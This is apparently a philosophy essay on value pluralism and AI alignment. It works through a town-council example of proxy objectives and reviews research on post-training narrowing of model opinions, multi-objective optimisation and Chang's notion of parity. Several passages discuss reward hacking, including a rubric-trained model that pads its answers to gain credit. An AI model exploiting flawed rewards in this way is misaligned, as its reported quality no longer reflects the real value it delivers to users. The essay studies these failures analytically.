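To show that the second council neglects a value, a critic must also show that the highest-scoring available option leaves some genuine value with nothing. This depends on both the formula and the options. When the town can divide its effort freely, the rule 3x + 2y leaves it without music. If the town had to choose between (5, 5) and (6, 0), the same rule would favour (5, 5), by 25 to 18. The weights alone therefore don't show whether a value will be neglected, and neither does a long list of values. A genuine value can also be left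 with nothing if the formula omits it and the highest-scoring option happens to contain none of it. The critic must show the same thing if the council gives one value an enormous weight so that it overrides the rest.

If the council says that its score gives the true order of every pair of outcomes, a pluralist who thinks that some outcomes are unranked can also object that this claim is untrue. The council can avoid this objection by admitting that some of its decisions could reasonably have gone the other way.

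## What optimisation does to values left out

Suppose the town council has 10 units of effort to share among scholarship (x), music (y) and mercy (z), which requires judges to spend time hearing pleas. The council maximises 3 ln(1 + x) + 2 ln(1 + y), which leaves mercy out. Moving an hour from pleas to scholarship or music always raises this score, so the council chooses x = 6.2, y = 3.8 and z = 0. The judges then hear no pleas, even if nobody on the council dislikes mercy.

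If the council adds ln(1 + z) to its formula, the best division becomes about (5.5, 3.3, 1.2), so the town gives up a little scholarship and music to regain some mercy. The new term needs enough weight, because if the council adds only 0.4 ln(1 + z), mercy still gets nothing.

| Term for mercy in the formula | Scholarship | Music | Mercy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 0.4 ln(1 + z) | 6.2 | 3.8 | 0 |
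| 0.5 ln(1 + z) | 6.1 | 3.7 | 0.2 |
| ln(1 + z) | 5.5 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

A council that lists two of three genuine values and neglects the third is an example of Williams's claim, when that claim is stated in terms of the number of values. The shorter list is a proxy objective, which people optimise in place of what they really want.

### A theorem about unmentioned attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about a set of attributes of the world and has a robot, which stands for any AI system, improve it. She cannot list all the attributes, so she gives the robot a proxy objective that includes only some of them. The robot then changes the world step by step towards the highest proxy score it can reach.

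In the model, the person always prefers more of each attribute, and the proxy score rises with every attribute it includes. Each attribute has a minimum. Increasing any attribute uses up some of a limited resource, such as time or money, which leaves less for the others.

Under these assumptions, if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum in that state. Suppose instead that the judges still spent an hour on pleas in the final state. The robot could raise its score by cutting that hour and using the time for a little more music, so that state does not have the highest score and cannot be final.

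This proof doesn't depend on how much the person cares about mercy, or on whether anyone can compare mercy with music, so a pluralist who believes that values share no common scale can accept it.

A second theorem does need a common scale, because it assumes that a single number measures everything the person cares about. It gives the exact conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy eventually lowers that number without limit. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and some attribute left out of the proxy must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere.

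The town does not meet this last condition, because mercy cannot fall below zero. If 3 ln(1 + x) + 2 ln(1 + y) + ln(1 + z) expresses everything the council cares about, the town scores 9.32 with mercy on the list and 9.06 without it. The loss is small by this measure, though the people whose pleas go unheard may think the measure is wrong. The theorem about unmentioned attributes predicts that a value will disappear, but someone still has to judge how bad its loss is.

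Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a website that ranks posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Space and attention are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective. Maximising these two would give about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1, whereas 5 of each of the four would give 20. In the simulation, the total rises at first and then falls, ending below its starting level whichever two attributes the designers choose.

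### Two remedies and their limits

One remedy is to forbid the robot from changing anything its objective does not mention. Every gain in the proxy score is then a real gain, because everything else stays the same. But there are many unmentioned attributes, and some are unknown, so it is hard to instruct a robot to leave them all alone.

Another remedy is for the person to keep watching the robot and changing its objective, but this guarantees nothing by itself. The robot might destroy much mercy for a tiny gain in music before anyone could react, so the only completely safe policy would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better result by assuming that the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the person's reactions. She can then steadily improve things by listing the attributes she currently cares about most, relative to the resources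 they require.

The remedies work best together. In each round, the person lists the attribute where a little more effort would do the most good and the one where it would do the least, and the robot changes only those two. Suppose the council notices at (6.2, 3.8, 0) that mercy has fallen to zero. It holds music fixed, trades scholarship against mercy, and reaches (5.15, 3.8, 1.05). Effort on music now does the least good, so the council trades music against scholarship and reaches about (5.6, 3.4, 1.05), which is close to the best division. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such rounds converge on the best possible state.

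This procedure requires the council to know how much it cares about every attribute, including those that have fallen to zero. People who have forgotten a value, as the people on the coast forgot hospitality, would not put it on the list and could complete every round without considering it.

### When left-out values survive

A value left out of the objective can survive if it needs none of the resources that the listed values use. Suppose the town also values candour, and telling the truth in council takes no longer than lying. Maximising scholarship and music then gives the councillors no reason either to give up candour or to keep it, so their candour depends on their habits and on what people outside the council expect of them.

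Some values also rise together. If choirs sing better when their members are friends, a council that lists only music as a goal will still leave time for friendship, but only as much as improves the singing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such cases from their model by assuming that increasing any attribute always uses up resources.

Weak optimisation can protect a value too. Suppose the town starts at (2, 2, 6), with judges who spend most of the town's effort on pleas, and the council moves effort steadily towards (6.2, 3.8, 0). By the formula that includes mercy, the town's score rises from 7.4 to 9.3 about four fifths of the way along, then falls to 9.1. A council that stopped there would have done very well with a formula that left out mercy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit flawed rewards, describes the same pattern early in training,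 when a high proxy reward goes with real quality.

It is hard to know when to stop optimising, though. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers can never fully capture what they want in a formal objective, or locate in advance the point where further optimisation becomes harmful. They conclude that there should be a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. We can see the town's turning point only because the example gives the complete formula, and a council that had that formula would have no reason to use the incomplete one.

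An AI system may also respond to more than its formal objective. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that responds partly to an evaluation and partly to what its designers want. It adapts a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about workers who shift their effort to the tasks an employer can measure. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the agent. If a quality has true weight w and the evaluation gives it weight r, the agent acts as though its weight were λr + (1 − λ)w. If the evaluation misses the quality, r is 0 and the weight is only (1 − λ)w.

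Suppose the town's officials behave like this agent, with λ at 0.5, and the evaluation weighs scholarship and music correctly but leaves out mercy. The officials then give mercy a weight of 0.5 instead of 1, and spend 0.2 units of effort on it instead of 1.2. Once λ rises above about 0.58, they spend none. If the first few minutes spent on mercy were valuable enough, it would always get some effort, though still less than it should.

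Wang and Huang call this underinvestment "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Their model supports this only for qualities that compete for effort. It gives each quality a separate return on effort, so friendship cannot improve the singing. It also assumes that the evaluation always has some influence of its own on the agent. Within those limits, the model is closer than the earlier theorem to Williams's idea that neglect is a matter of degree.

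### Narrower answers from language models

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to follow people's instructions and suit their preferences, a stage called post-training. Because post-training optimises the model's answers, researchers have asked whether it makes the model represent fewer points of view.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reported early evidence that post-training can make models' answers to opinion questions less like people's. It compared the answers before and after post-training using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two groups divide their answers in exactly the same way. The distance from American respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality test, where the distance fell from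 0.60 to 0.44, but it was unclear whether the two versions of GPT-3 were a matched pair. Sorensen and colleagues called for larger tests.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports a similar effect, with models matching human behaviour better before post-training in almost every comparison. The average differences are small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations depending on the type of model, but the gap between the original and instruction-tuned versions grew over successive generations of the Qwen models.

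*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test that combined 20 survey questions with five personas each, a persona being a description of the person whose answer the model should give. In 57 of the 100 combinations, the model gave the same answer all 50 times. This is partly to be expected, because one person would usually repeat herself too. A more telling test set a target of one answer 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. In 200 attempts, the model never gave the second answer. As the title says, the models can describe a spread of answers that they do not produce, so a narrow spread does not show that they have lost all trace of the other answers.

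Post-training also seems to leave some kinds of variety alone. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) measured the variety of the arguments that models give in support of each value. On one set of everyday dilemmas, post-training hardly changed this variety for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and slightly increased it for Mistral 7B. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns, however, that varied answers may reflect a model's unsupported uncertainty and fail to cover the positions people actually hold.

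The spread of a model's answers is a rough guide to the range of its values, since a model that always told the magistrate not to favour his friend might still give loyalty proper weight in harder cases.

### Losing the other point of view

A better test is whether a model can still answer from a given point of view when asked. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each matching one end of a cultural scale, such as individualism to collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one end of a scale at a time, covering both ends of six scales.

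Early in training, the models already chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they became worse at answering from the other side when a prompt told them to. Refusals explained only a small part of this decline. On most questions where the models didn't follow the instruction, they also failed to identify which answer belonged to the other side. By the end, Llama 3.1 scored close to zero on both tasks.

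The earlier training had probably made the other point of view hard to reach without erasing it, although the result looks more like forgetting a value than rejecting it. When Dierking and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 a little training in matching answers to points of view, it recovered to over 90 per cent on both tasks while mostly keeping its favoured side as the default. A society that had forgotten hospitality could hardly recover it so quickly. Some models that failed the multiple-choice questions could also still argue for the other side in their own words, although this ability declined later. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery may partly reflect the similar wording of the two tasks.

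The experiment shows what strong one-sided training can do, but developers normally train a model on many objectives at once. The training also marked every answer from the other side as the worse one, which is closer to suppressing a value than to omitting it. The council with the short formula left out mercy but did not penalise it.

### Outvoted opinions

A model can also lose a minority's opinion because the majority supplied more of its training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on eleven mixtures of the two groups' answers, ranging from all one group's to all the other's.

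If 70 per cent of the training answers come from one group, a model that copied the mixture would side with that group about 70 per cent of the time. Every method Liu and colleagues tried made the models side with the larger group more often than that on questions the training covered. The models also moved towards the larger group on questions it did not cover, but less. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the mixture.

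Some of these preferences were hard to remove. Further training on example answers could restore an even balance if the new examples were mixed in roughly equal shares. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, left a strong preference largely in place unless a clear majority of the new data came from the opposing group.

The mathematics of a common training method may explain why small majorities can have large effects. The method maximises reward while penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour, and a larger value of the parameter β means a weaker penalty. Dierking and colleagues show that if one perspective always earns at least Δ more reward than another, training multiplies the odds in favour of the first by at least exp(βΔ). If the two start level and Δ is 0.1, the odds after training are at least 2.7 to 1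 when β is 10 and at least 148 to 1 when β is 50.

One proposal is for developers to set a target share for each perspective and penalise the model for departing from it. If the penalty is fixed, a perspective with a positive target never vanishes, however large β becomes. In early tests, a model moved closer to its target on one cultural scale while being rewarded on another.

Outvoting a minority does not always remove a value. If two thirds of a town want an opera house, one third want a choir school, and all of them care only about music, the minority loses the vote but the town still pursues music. A town can also neglect a value without outvoting anyone, as when everyone cares about mercy but the council leaves it out because nobody knows how to measure it.

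LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, similarly distinguishes the problem of badly specified objectives from the problem of whose interests count, and points out that solving one does not solve the other. Both problems can occur together, for example if only a small religious group cared about a shared day of rest and the rest of the town outvoted it. Williams's argument is about the loss of the day of rest, not whether the vote was fair to the group.

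### What much-cited alignment papers say about values

Omitted values are easier to notice when the designers of an objective have said which values they meant to include. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found that most researchers do not say which values they mean to include. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential papers on training models with human preferences. They ranked these by number of citations, discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two people read each paper and answered a list of questions about it.

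Of the 94 papers, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 91 per cent did not specify whose values they referred to. Most used preferences in place of values (82 per cent) and some form of utility maximisation (87 per cent). These last two figures partly reflect the sample, since papers that cite work on preference training are likely to use preferences and maximise a reward.

A single score can combine many values, so aligning models by optimising preferences does not require believing that values are monist, though Smart and colleagues argue that it does. Their data also cannot show how many of the papers are monist, because readers agreed only 54 per cent of the time about whether a paper was monist or pluralist. They put overall agreement at around 85 per cent, but the fifteen questions in their table average about 70 per cent. Readers agreed 75 per cent of the time about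 whether a paper defined values. That result matters more here, because nobody can compare an objective with intended values that its designers never wrote down.

### Would a better list be enough?

In the example, adding mercy to the council's list brings it back, and adding a term is the right response whenever somebody notices an omission. But the theorem still applies to any value the council cares about and doesn't list. The council also has to choose the weights, since a listed value with too small a weight gets nothing. Spizzirri argues that even a full list would not supply correct weights, because incommensurable values have none.

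Language-model developers already use long lists of criteria in rubric-based training. Each question comes with its own list, called a rubric, and a second AI model checks the answer against it. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on thousands of medical and scientific questions, and used three stronger AI models as judges.

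Some of the failures came from poor checking. With a weak checker, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39 per cent at the first measurement to 65 per cent by the end. With a strong checker, that share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

Better checking did not solve the problem of omissions, however. Even with the strong checker, judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model, while those without rubrics preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, which encouraged longer answers with more claims. Their evidence is only correlational, and all the judges were AI models. Still, this experiment is the closest of these to the council's mistake, because accuracy and concision declined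 even though the training did not penalise them.

Better rubrics may not solve this problem if they stay fixed during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a method that revises the rubric while the model trains on it. Training a model from the start on the final, improved rubric recovered only 5.0 per cent of the method's gains in one comparison and 20.7 per cent in another. Most of the benefit seems to have come from changing the rubric as the model's errors changed. These gains were on tests of answer quality, so they provide little direct evidence about values such as mercy, but they support Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's view that writing an objective should be a continuing process.

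*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a simpler measure, which leaves the rubric unchanged but scores a random selection of its criteria each time. This can make a model less likely to exploit particular criteria, but it cannot add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

The number of things worth listing may also grow faster than anyone can list them. Wang and Huang point out that when an AI agent can combine tools, evaluators have to consider pairs of tools as well as each tool alone. Ten tools make 45 pairs, and twenty make 190. If evaluators can only add checks in proportion to the number of tools, the share of tools and pairs they cover falls towards zero as the number of tools grows. Most of these checks concern whether the agent does its job properly, but they can also involve values. An assistant that can both read a private diary and send email can betray a confidence in a way that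 neither tool would allow alone.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a related conclusion from a different model, in which people and AI systems exchange information until they nearly agree. It proves that nobody can guarantee efficient alignment on every task, and concludes that people have to choose which tasks matter. Even a complete list could go out of date. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the problem of deciding what an AI system should aim at from those of finding out what people want and keeping up when the target changes.

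The council can partly protect values it has not thought of by optimising less of the town's effort. Suppose it applies the short formula to 9 units and lets residents use the tenth as they like. If they spend it on mercy, the town gets (5.6, 3.4, 1) and scores 9.32 on the formula that includes mercy, almost exactly what it would have scored if the council had included mercy. They might instead spend it on something no councillor had considered. If they waste it, the score falls to 8.6, and the town has given up some scholarship and music without gaining anything in return.

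## Choosing among values without a common scale

A council that lists every value it can think of still has to choose between plans that favour different values. Pluralists think it can do this well without a common scale. A natural objection is that a person who chooses one thing over another must value it more, so enough of her choices would reveal the scale she has been using.

### What a choice reveals

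A single choice is consistent with many rankings of values. According to this objection, the man who spends his Saturdays with a sick friend has ranked loyalty above fairness to his neighbours. But he may always put friends first, or put illness first whoever is ill, or go only because the neighbours can manage without him for a month. He may also have no ranking. If someone tosses a coin to choose between two plans, an observer who sees only the result can't tell her from someone with a firm preference.

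Suppose an observer watches the man for years and finds that his choices form a consistent order. This order ranks his options but need not rank his values. He might put loyalty first at the bedside but, as a magistrate, put justice first and convict a friend. The observer can assign a number to each option, as the clerk did with the judges' verdicts, but the man didn't consult those numbers when he chose. Similarly, a fielder running to catch a ball doesn't solve the equation that describes his path.

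A long friendship and a serious illness are good reasons for the man to go. The objector may reply that without a ranking in mind the man would be choosing arbitrarily, but he can act on these reasons without knowing what he would do if the illness were milder or the neighbours destitute. Anyone writing a rule to cover all cases would have to answer those questions in advance.

### Judgement and algorithms

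Berlin and Williams call the man's conclusion a judgement of importance, meaning a judgement that one consideration matters more than another in a particular context. They deny that a priority rule would make agreement easier. People who share judgements of importance will agree about cases, just as people who share a rule will agree about the cases they think it covers. People who disagree about importance are at least as likely to disagree about the rule. Someone who thinks the man was right to go to his friend is unlikely to accept "justice always comes first" as a neutral way to settle the matter.

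They then make the stronger claim that no mechanical procedure can sort the conflicts better left to rules from those better left to judgement. They conclude that "practical decision could not in principle be made completely algorithmic", that is, reduced entirely to steps someone could follow without using judgement.

They give little argument for the words "in principle". Nobody has an agreed rule for when loyalty should give way to justice, but a rule that fits good judgements may still exist. Strong chess players long relied on a feel for positions that they could not reduce to rules, yet programs now play better than any human.

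In one sense, there is always a rule that matches every good judgement. People will only ever face a finite number of conflicts between values, so the rule could be a list of those conflicts with the right verdict for each. The list would be useless as a guide, because someone would have to judge each case in order to write it.

If there are infinitely many possible cases, there might be no algorithm that matches good judgement in all of them. Every algorithm is a finite text, so one could number them all 1, 2, 3 and so on. Georg Cantor's work on infinity shows that there are too many ways of assigning "justice" or "loyalty" to an endless series of cases to number them like this. Most of these assignments therefore have no algorithm. But some do, such as "always justice", so this doesn't show whether good judgement has one.

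A statistical model is a more realistic candidate. Suppose developers trained one on the decisions of wise judges, and it predicted their verdicts in new cases almost perfectly. The model would be an algorithm that fits their judgement, although nobody could state it as a principle. Berlin and Williams can't exclude this possibility by pointing to the lack of an agreed rule.

Judgement would still have a role that it lacks in chess. Checkmate settles who won a game, whatever the experts think of the moves. If the model and the judges disagreed about the friend in the dock, no such result would show which was right, and someone would have to look at the case again and weigh the reasons. The model could do much of the judges' work, but people would need judgement to tell whether it did so well. Berlin and Williams are more convincing if they mean this than if they mean that no program could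 ever match a good judge.

### Parity

Judges may also study a case thoroughly and find that neither option is better. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks many such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says ethics, law and economics all wrongly assume there are only the last three relations. One length must be greater than, less than or equal to another, but she denies that values work this way.

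The usual case for a fourth relation starts with the small-improvement argument. Suppose a woman can become a teacher or a boat-builder, and she knows a great deal about both careers.

1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. Boat-building with an extra £200 a year is better than boat-building without it.
3. Boat-building with the extra £200 is still not better than teaching.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
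5. So the two original careers are not equally good.

The same reasoning showed earlier that the societies (8,0,0) and (5,4,2) are not equally good. It does not show that the careers are on a par, because they might be impossible to compare. To argue that they are comparable, a defender of parity can start with a boat-builder so bad that all his boats sink. Teaching is plainly better than his career, so the two can be compared. If his skill then improves a little at a time until he has the career the woman is considering, it would be odd for one small improvement to make comparison impossible. So the original careers seem comparable too.

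The weakness of this argument is its form. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Likewise, a series of small steps may lead from careers that people can compare to careers that they can't.

The choice may instead be hard because the woman doesn't know which career is better. *Artificial intelligence and value alignment*, an abstract for a lecture Chang gave at the Australian National University, distinguishes hard choices from uncertainty, incompleteness and indeterminacy. Ignorance is hard to rule out when someone is choosing a career, but it is a less likely explanation when she has just heard two songs and can't say that she enjoyed either more, even after hearing a slightly better recording of one.

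Another possibility is that "better" is vague, as "tall" is. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) explains how Chang distinguishes this from parity. She holds that when options are on a par, the way they compare never makes it permissible to pick one arbitrarily. A clerk may toss a coin to decide whether to file a blue-green tile under blue or green, but choosing a career that way seems wrong. The paper itself holds that arbitrary picking is acceptable in some hard choices. This seems right, since someone might sensibly toss a coin between two careers after a year of fruitless thought. People may object to the coin toss only because so much is at stake, which would not show that there is a fourth relation.

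Pluralists can leave this dispute open, because a single score misrepresents the woman's options on every account except ignorance. Using a pair of scoring rules, as with the university and the college, avoids this misrepresentation.

| Career | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 10 | 8 |
| Boat-building | 8 | 10 |
| Boat-building with £200 more | 8.1 | 10.1 |

The better-paid boat-building job ranks above the other boat-building job under both rules, and neither ranks above teaching under both. But the same table would also fit careers that nobody could compare, so it does not distinguish parity from incomparability.

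### Machines that stop and ask

Chang thinks AI designers should take hard choices into account. According to the ANU abstract, existing methods assume that a system facing A and B must select A, select B or choose arbitrarily. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* quotes her alternative, that in a hard choice "a machine should halt its processing and await human input". A program that awards a scholarship might rank most applicants by itself, find that a violinist and a chemist are on a par, and stop to ask the committee.

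Chang holds that by committing themselves to an option, people can create reasons that make the choice rational. If so, the committee would do more than supply missing information, and a program could not replace it even by predicting its decision correctly, because the prediction would not commit anyone to the option. Someone who rejects this view could still want the program to ask the committee, because the committee has to answer for the award.

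Her proposal also concerns what the program measures. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports her argument that designers wrongly use non-evaluative stand-ins for evaluative goals in many circumstances. If the scholarship program measured promise by exam marks alone, it would select the applicant with the higher marks without detecting that the choice was hard. She wants systems that mostly process facts about value instead. But somebody must first judge how much promise each applicant shows, so the program would depend on human judgement well before it paused for human input.

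Chang's project has an AI safety research grant from the British funding body UKRI, according to *The Parity Model* from Oxford's Faculty of Law. According to the ANU abstract, work has begun on versions that use explicit symbols and others that use language models.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) applies the idea of parity to groups of people with a stake in an AI system. But a group can disagree without facing a hard choice in Chang's sense. If half the committee is sure that the violinist is better and the other half is sure that the chemist is, nobody thinks the two are on a par. The committee may need a fair vote more than further comparison of the applicants.

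### Keeping the values as separate numbers

Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives a system a separate reward for each value. Suppose a program schedules a town hall's events for the year and receives one reward for scholarship and another for music, so that each booking earns a pair of numbers. The program adds these pairs with the formula **v** = Σ γᵗ**R**ₜ, where **R**ₜ is the pair earned at step t and γ is a discount, usually slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a lecture worth (4, 0) now and a concert worth (0, 10) at the next step give a total of (4, 9).

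Suppose the program compares five timetables, scored (10, 0), (8, 5), (6, 4), (4, 8) and (0, 10) on the two values. It can discard (6, 4), because (8, 5) offers more of both. The other four are Pareto-efficient. This sorting doesn't require knowing how much music a unit of scholarship is worth.

Vamplew and colleagues describe two ways to continue. If people already know how they want to combine the totals, the program can learn the single best policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. If they don't know, or may change their minds, it can learn a set of policies, each best under some utility function, and people can choose from the set when they use the system. If the program tries only utility functions that are weighted sums, it will miss compromises such as the town's small college.

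Most of the method's algorithms run efficiently with only a few objectives, and most research considers between two and four. Vamplew and colleagues note that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values would require ten. The set of efficient options also tends to grow as designers add values, because an option stays in the set if it beats each rival on even one value. For very large models, learning the whole set may be impractical. One alternative is to train a separate copy of the model for each objective and then blend the copies' internal settings in the proportions people want.

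Designers can also give each *person* a separate number and then combine the numbers with a rule meant to be fair. The generalised Gini function puts the largest weight on whoever is worst off. Suppose one plan gives two people 9 and 1, another gives them 4 and 4, and the worse-off person gets two thirds of the weight. The first plan scores about 3.7 and the second scores 4, although simple addition favours the first by 10 to 8. Nash social welfare multiplies the numbers and takes a root, which for two people is the square root, so the first plan scores 3 and the second scores 4.

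If someone doubles every number on the first person's scale, the scores under Nash's rule become about 4.2 and 5.7, and the second plan still wins. Applied to scholarship and music, the rule would need no exchange rate between their units, though it would need a zero point for each. Yet it would rank every pair of options, which makes it the kind of general procedure that Berlin and Williams reject along with a common unit.

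### One option must still win

The program has found four efficient timetables, but the hall can follow only one each year. Spizzirri's objection in *The Specification Trap* applies here: the system must weight the values implicitly, choose arbitrarily or ask a person each time.

He makes the same objection to written principles. If developers tell a model to be helpful and harmless, the model still has to decide what to do each time the two conflict. He thinks adding preferences about how to settle conflicts doesn't help, because those preferences also express values and can conflict with each other.

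Spizzirri is right that an observer can usually find weights that fit a choice like the town's. If scholarship has a weight of 1, the timetable (8, 5) has the highest weighted sum when the weight on music is between 0.4 and about 1.33, and (4, 8) has the highest when it is between about 1.33 and 2. But the observer works out these ranges from the options and the choice. The townspeople may have compared the two timetables directly, and a choice that fits every weight from 0.4 to 1.33 hardly shows that they had a particular one in mind.

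One of Spizzirri's two objections to human choice is that people can't judge every decision an AI system makes. A system that moderates online posts, for example, has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, and nobody could review every post. People can still choose a whole policy from the efficient set and let the system apply it, just as the town can choose a timetable once a year without voting on every booking. But the policy then serves as a rule until people revise it, and pluralists expect it to give the wrong result in some cases.

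His other objection is that people's approval is only a fact about them and doesn't establish what they ought to approve. The objection is serious when a system uses approval as evidence. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent that watches a user's reactions. If the user seems displeased, the agent apologises, updates its model of the user's preferences and switches to another efficient policy. But an honest answer may displease the user, and that doesn't show that honesty was a mistake. The objection has less force when the town votes on a timetable, because the townspeople are entitled to make that decision. They may decide badly, but the program doesn't treat their vote as proof of what is best.

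A system that asks for help also has to know when to ask. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that agents using multi-objective optimisation cannot identify incommensurability. One difficulty is that two efficient options can be easy to choose between. Most people would easily prefer an option that scores (9, 4) on two values to one that scores (4, 5), though neither is better on both. An agent that asked about every such pair would waste people's time, but if it used one utility function throughout, it would never find a pair it couldn't rank. Designers could avoid some of this difficulty by making the agent ask whenever the stakes are high, whether or not the choice is hard.

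**Thresholds.** The town could require at least 4 units of each value. This rules out (10, 0) and (0, 10) without setting an exchange rate. If both of the remaining timetables are good enough, the town can toss a coin between them without abandoning its values, so an arbitrary choice is less damaging than Spizzirri suggests. But somebody has to set the threshold, and that choice can determine the result, just as a choice of weights can. At 5 units of each, only (8, 5) qualifies, and at 6 nothing does. A strict threshold of 4 would also reject a timetable with 3.9 units of music, however much scholarship it offered.

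The town might choose (8, 5) in a year when its school is short of teachers and (4, 8) in a year when an orchestra is visiting, without being inconsistent. But if the years are alike, it is harder to dismiss the idea that choices reveal a ranking. Suppose the town chooses (10, 0) one year and (0, 10) the next, for a total of (10, 10). If it had chosen (8, 5) and then (4, 8), it would have had (12, 13), which is more of both. The two choices were therefore wasteful together, although each was efficient on its own. No single weight fits both, because (10, 0) requires a weight on music of at most 0.4 and (0, 10) requires a weight of at least 2.

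The town can avoid the waste by comparing two-year plans and discarding any that another plan beats. It doesn't have to believe that scholarship and music contain amounts of the same thing. In this example, every two-year plan that survives fits some common weight. So the objector is partly right, since people who avoid waste over many similar choices may look as though they are using a scale. But several plans survive, and the town can't choose among them just by avoiding waste.

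The calculation also assumes that a unit of music is worth the same in both years. That kind of assumption often fails for values such as mercy. A court may spend more time on a plea from someone facing execution than on one about a small fine. These choices imply different exchange rates between mercy and time, but moving hours from the first plea to the second would not reduce waste.

### Whether truths about value form a system

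An AI system might not need a common scale if it could work out the right choice from what it already knew about values. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, doubts that it could. He starts from a 2024 remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that all true things are connected in a "relatively simple web of truth". If Amodei is right, a language model could use the truths it has learned to fill gaps and correct errors in its training data.

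Queloz illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. Someone looking at a noughts-and-crosses grid with a single cross can list many truths about where the cross is. If her list says that it is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, she can infer that it is not in the right-hand column, even if someone has deleted that truth from the list. A detective reasons similarly when false testimony eventually clashes with a fact he has established.

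Queloz thinks that truths about value give much less help of this kind. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is mistaken, but when a man believes that loyalty requires him to go to his friend and that fairness requires him to help his neighbours, it may be that neither belief is mistaken. He has to judge which matters more here, and he may regret not acting on the other. A model with all this information about his Saturdays could not deduce what he should do if the friend were only slightly ill.

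Queloz's argument requires only that truths about value, such as "loyalty favours going" and "fairness favours staying", do not together imply what the man should do. He sometimes says that such truths can be inconsistent, but that seems too strong, because these two do not contradict each other.

The weaker claim limits deduction more than it limits learning from examples. Cases of mercy and loyalty resemble one another, and people learn to judge new cases partly by discussing old ones, so a model might do so too. Queloz says only that it will be "significantly harder" for language models to capture truths about value comprehensively. Experiments are needed to determine how much harder. He cites an experiment in which people rated moral advice from the language model GPT-4o as more trustworthy and correct than advice from *The New York Times*'s ethics column. They found GPT-4o's advice persuasive,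 but their ratings can't establish that it was right.

Queloz also considers Kaleido, a model designed to represent conflicts of value. Given a situation such as lying to protect a friend's feelings, it generates a hundred considerations, removes the irrelevant and repeated ones, and scores the rest for relevance from 0 to 1. Queloz thinks such a list can remind people of things they had overlooked. But Kaleido's developers trained it on text written by GPT-4, so its scores come closer to predicting which values GPT-4 would mention than which ones people would find relevant. He argues that even if a better model could predict what people find relevant, a particular person would not learn from it what is most important to her in the case she faces.

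Queloz argues that nobody can hand over the last part of practical thought, deciding to act, to a machine. An adviser can tell a woman what the relevant considerations favour, but she still has to decide whether to act on the advice. Even if she resolves always to follow it, she has to decide how to act and whether to do so now or later. But Queloz accepts that this would be true even if all truths about value formed a perfect system, and the woman could ask the adviser about the timing too. So she has to make the decision her own, but the adviser may still know better than she does what she should decide.

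Queloz has a stronger case when the choice is personal. Someone deciding between philosophy and consulting may list every consideration correctly and still need to find out which ones matter most to them. Chang would say the person can create a reason by making a commitment, whereas Queloz thinks the person may be discovering something about who they are. On either view, they can't get the answer just by asking what anyone in their position should do.

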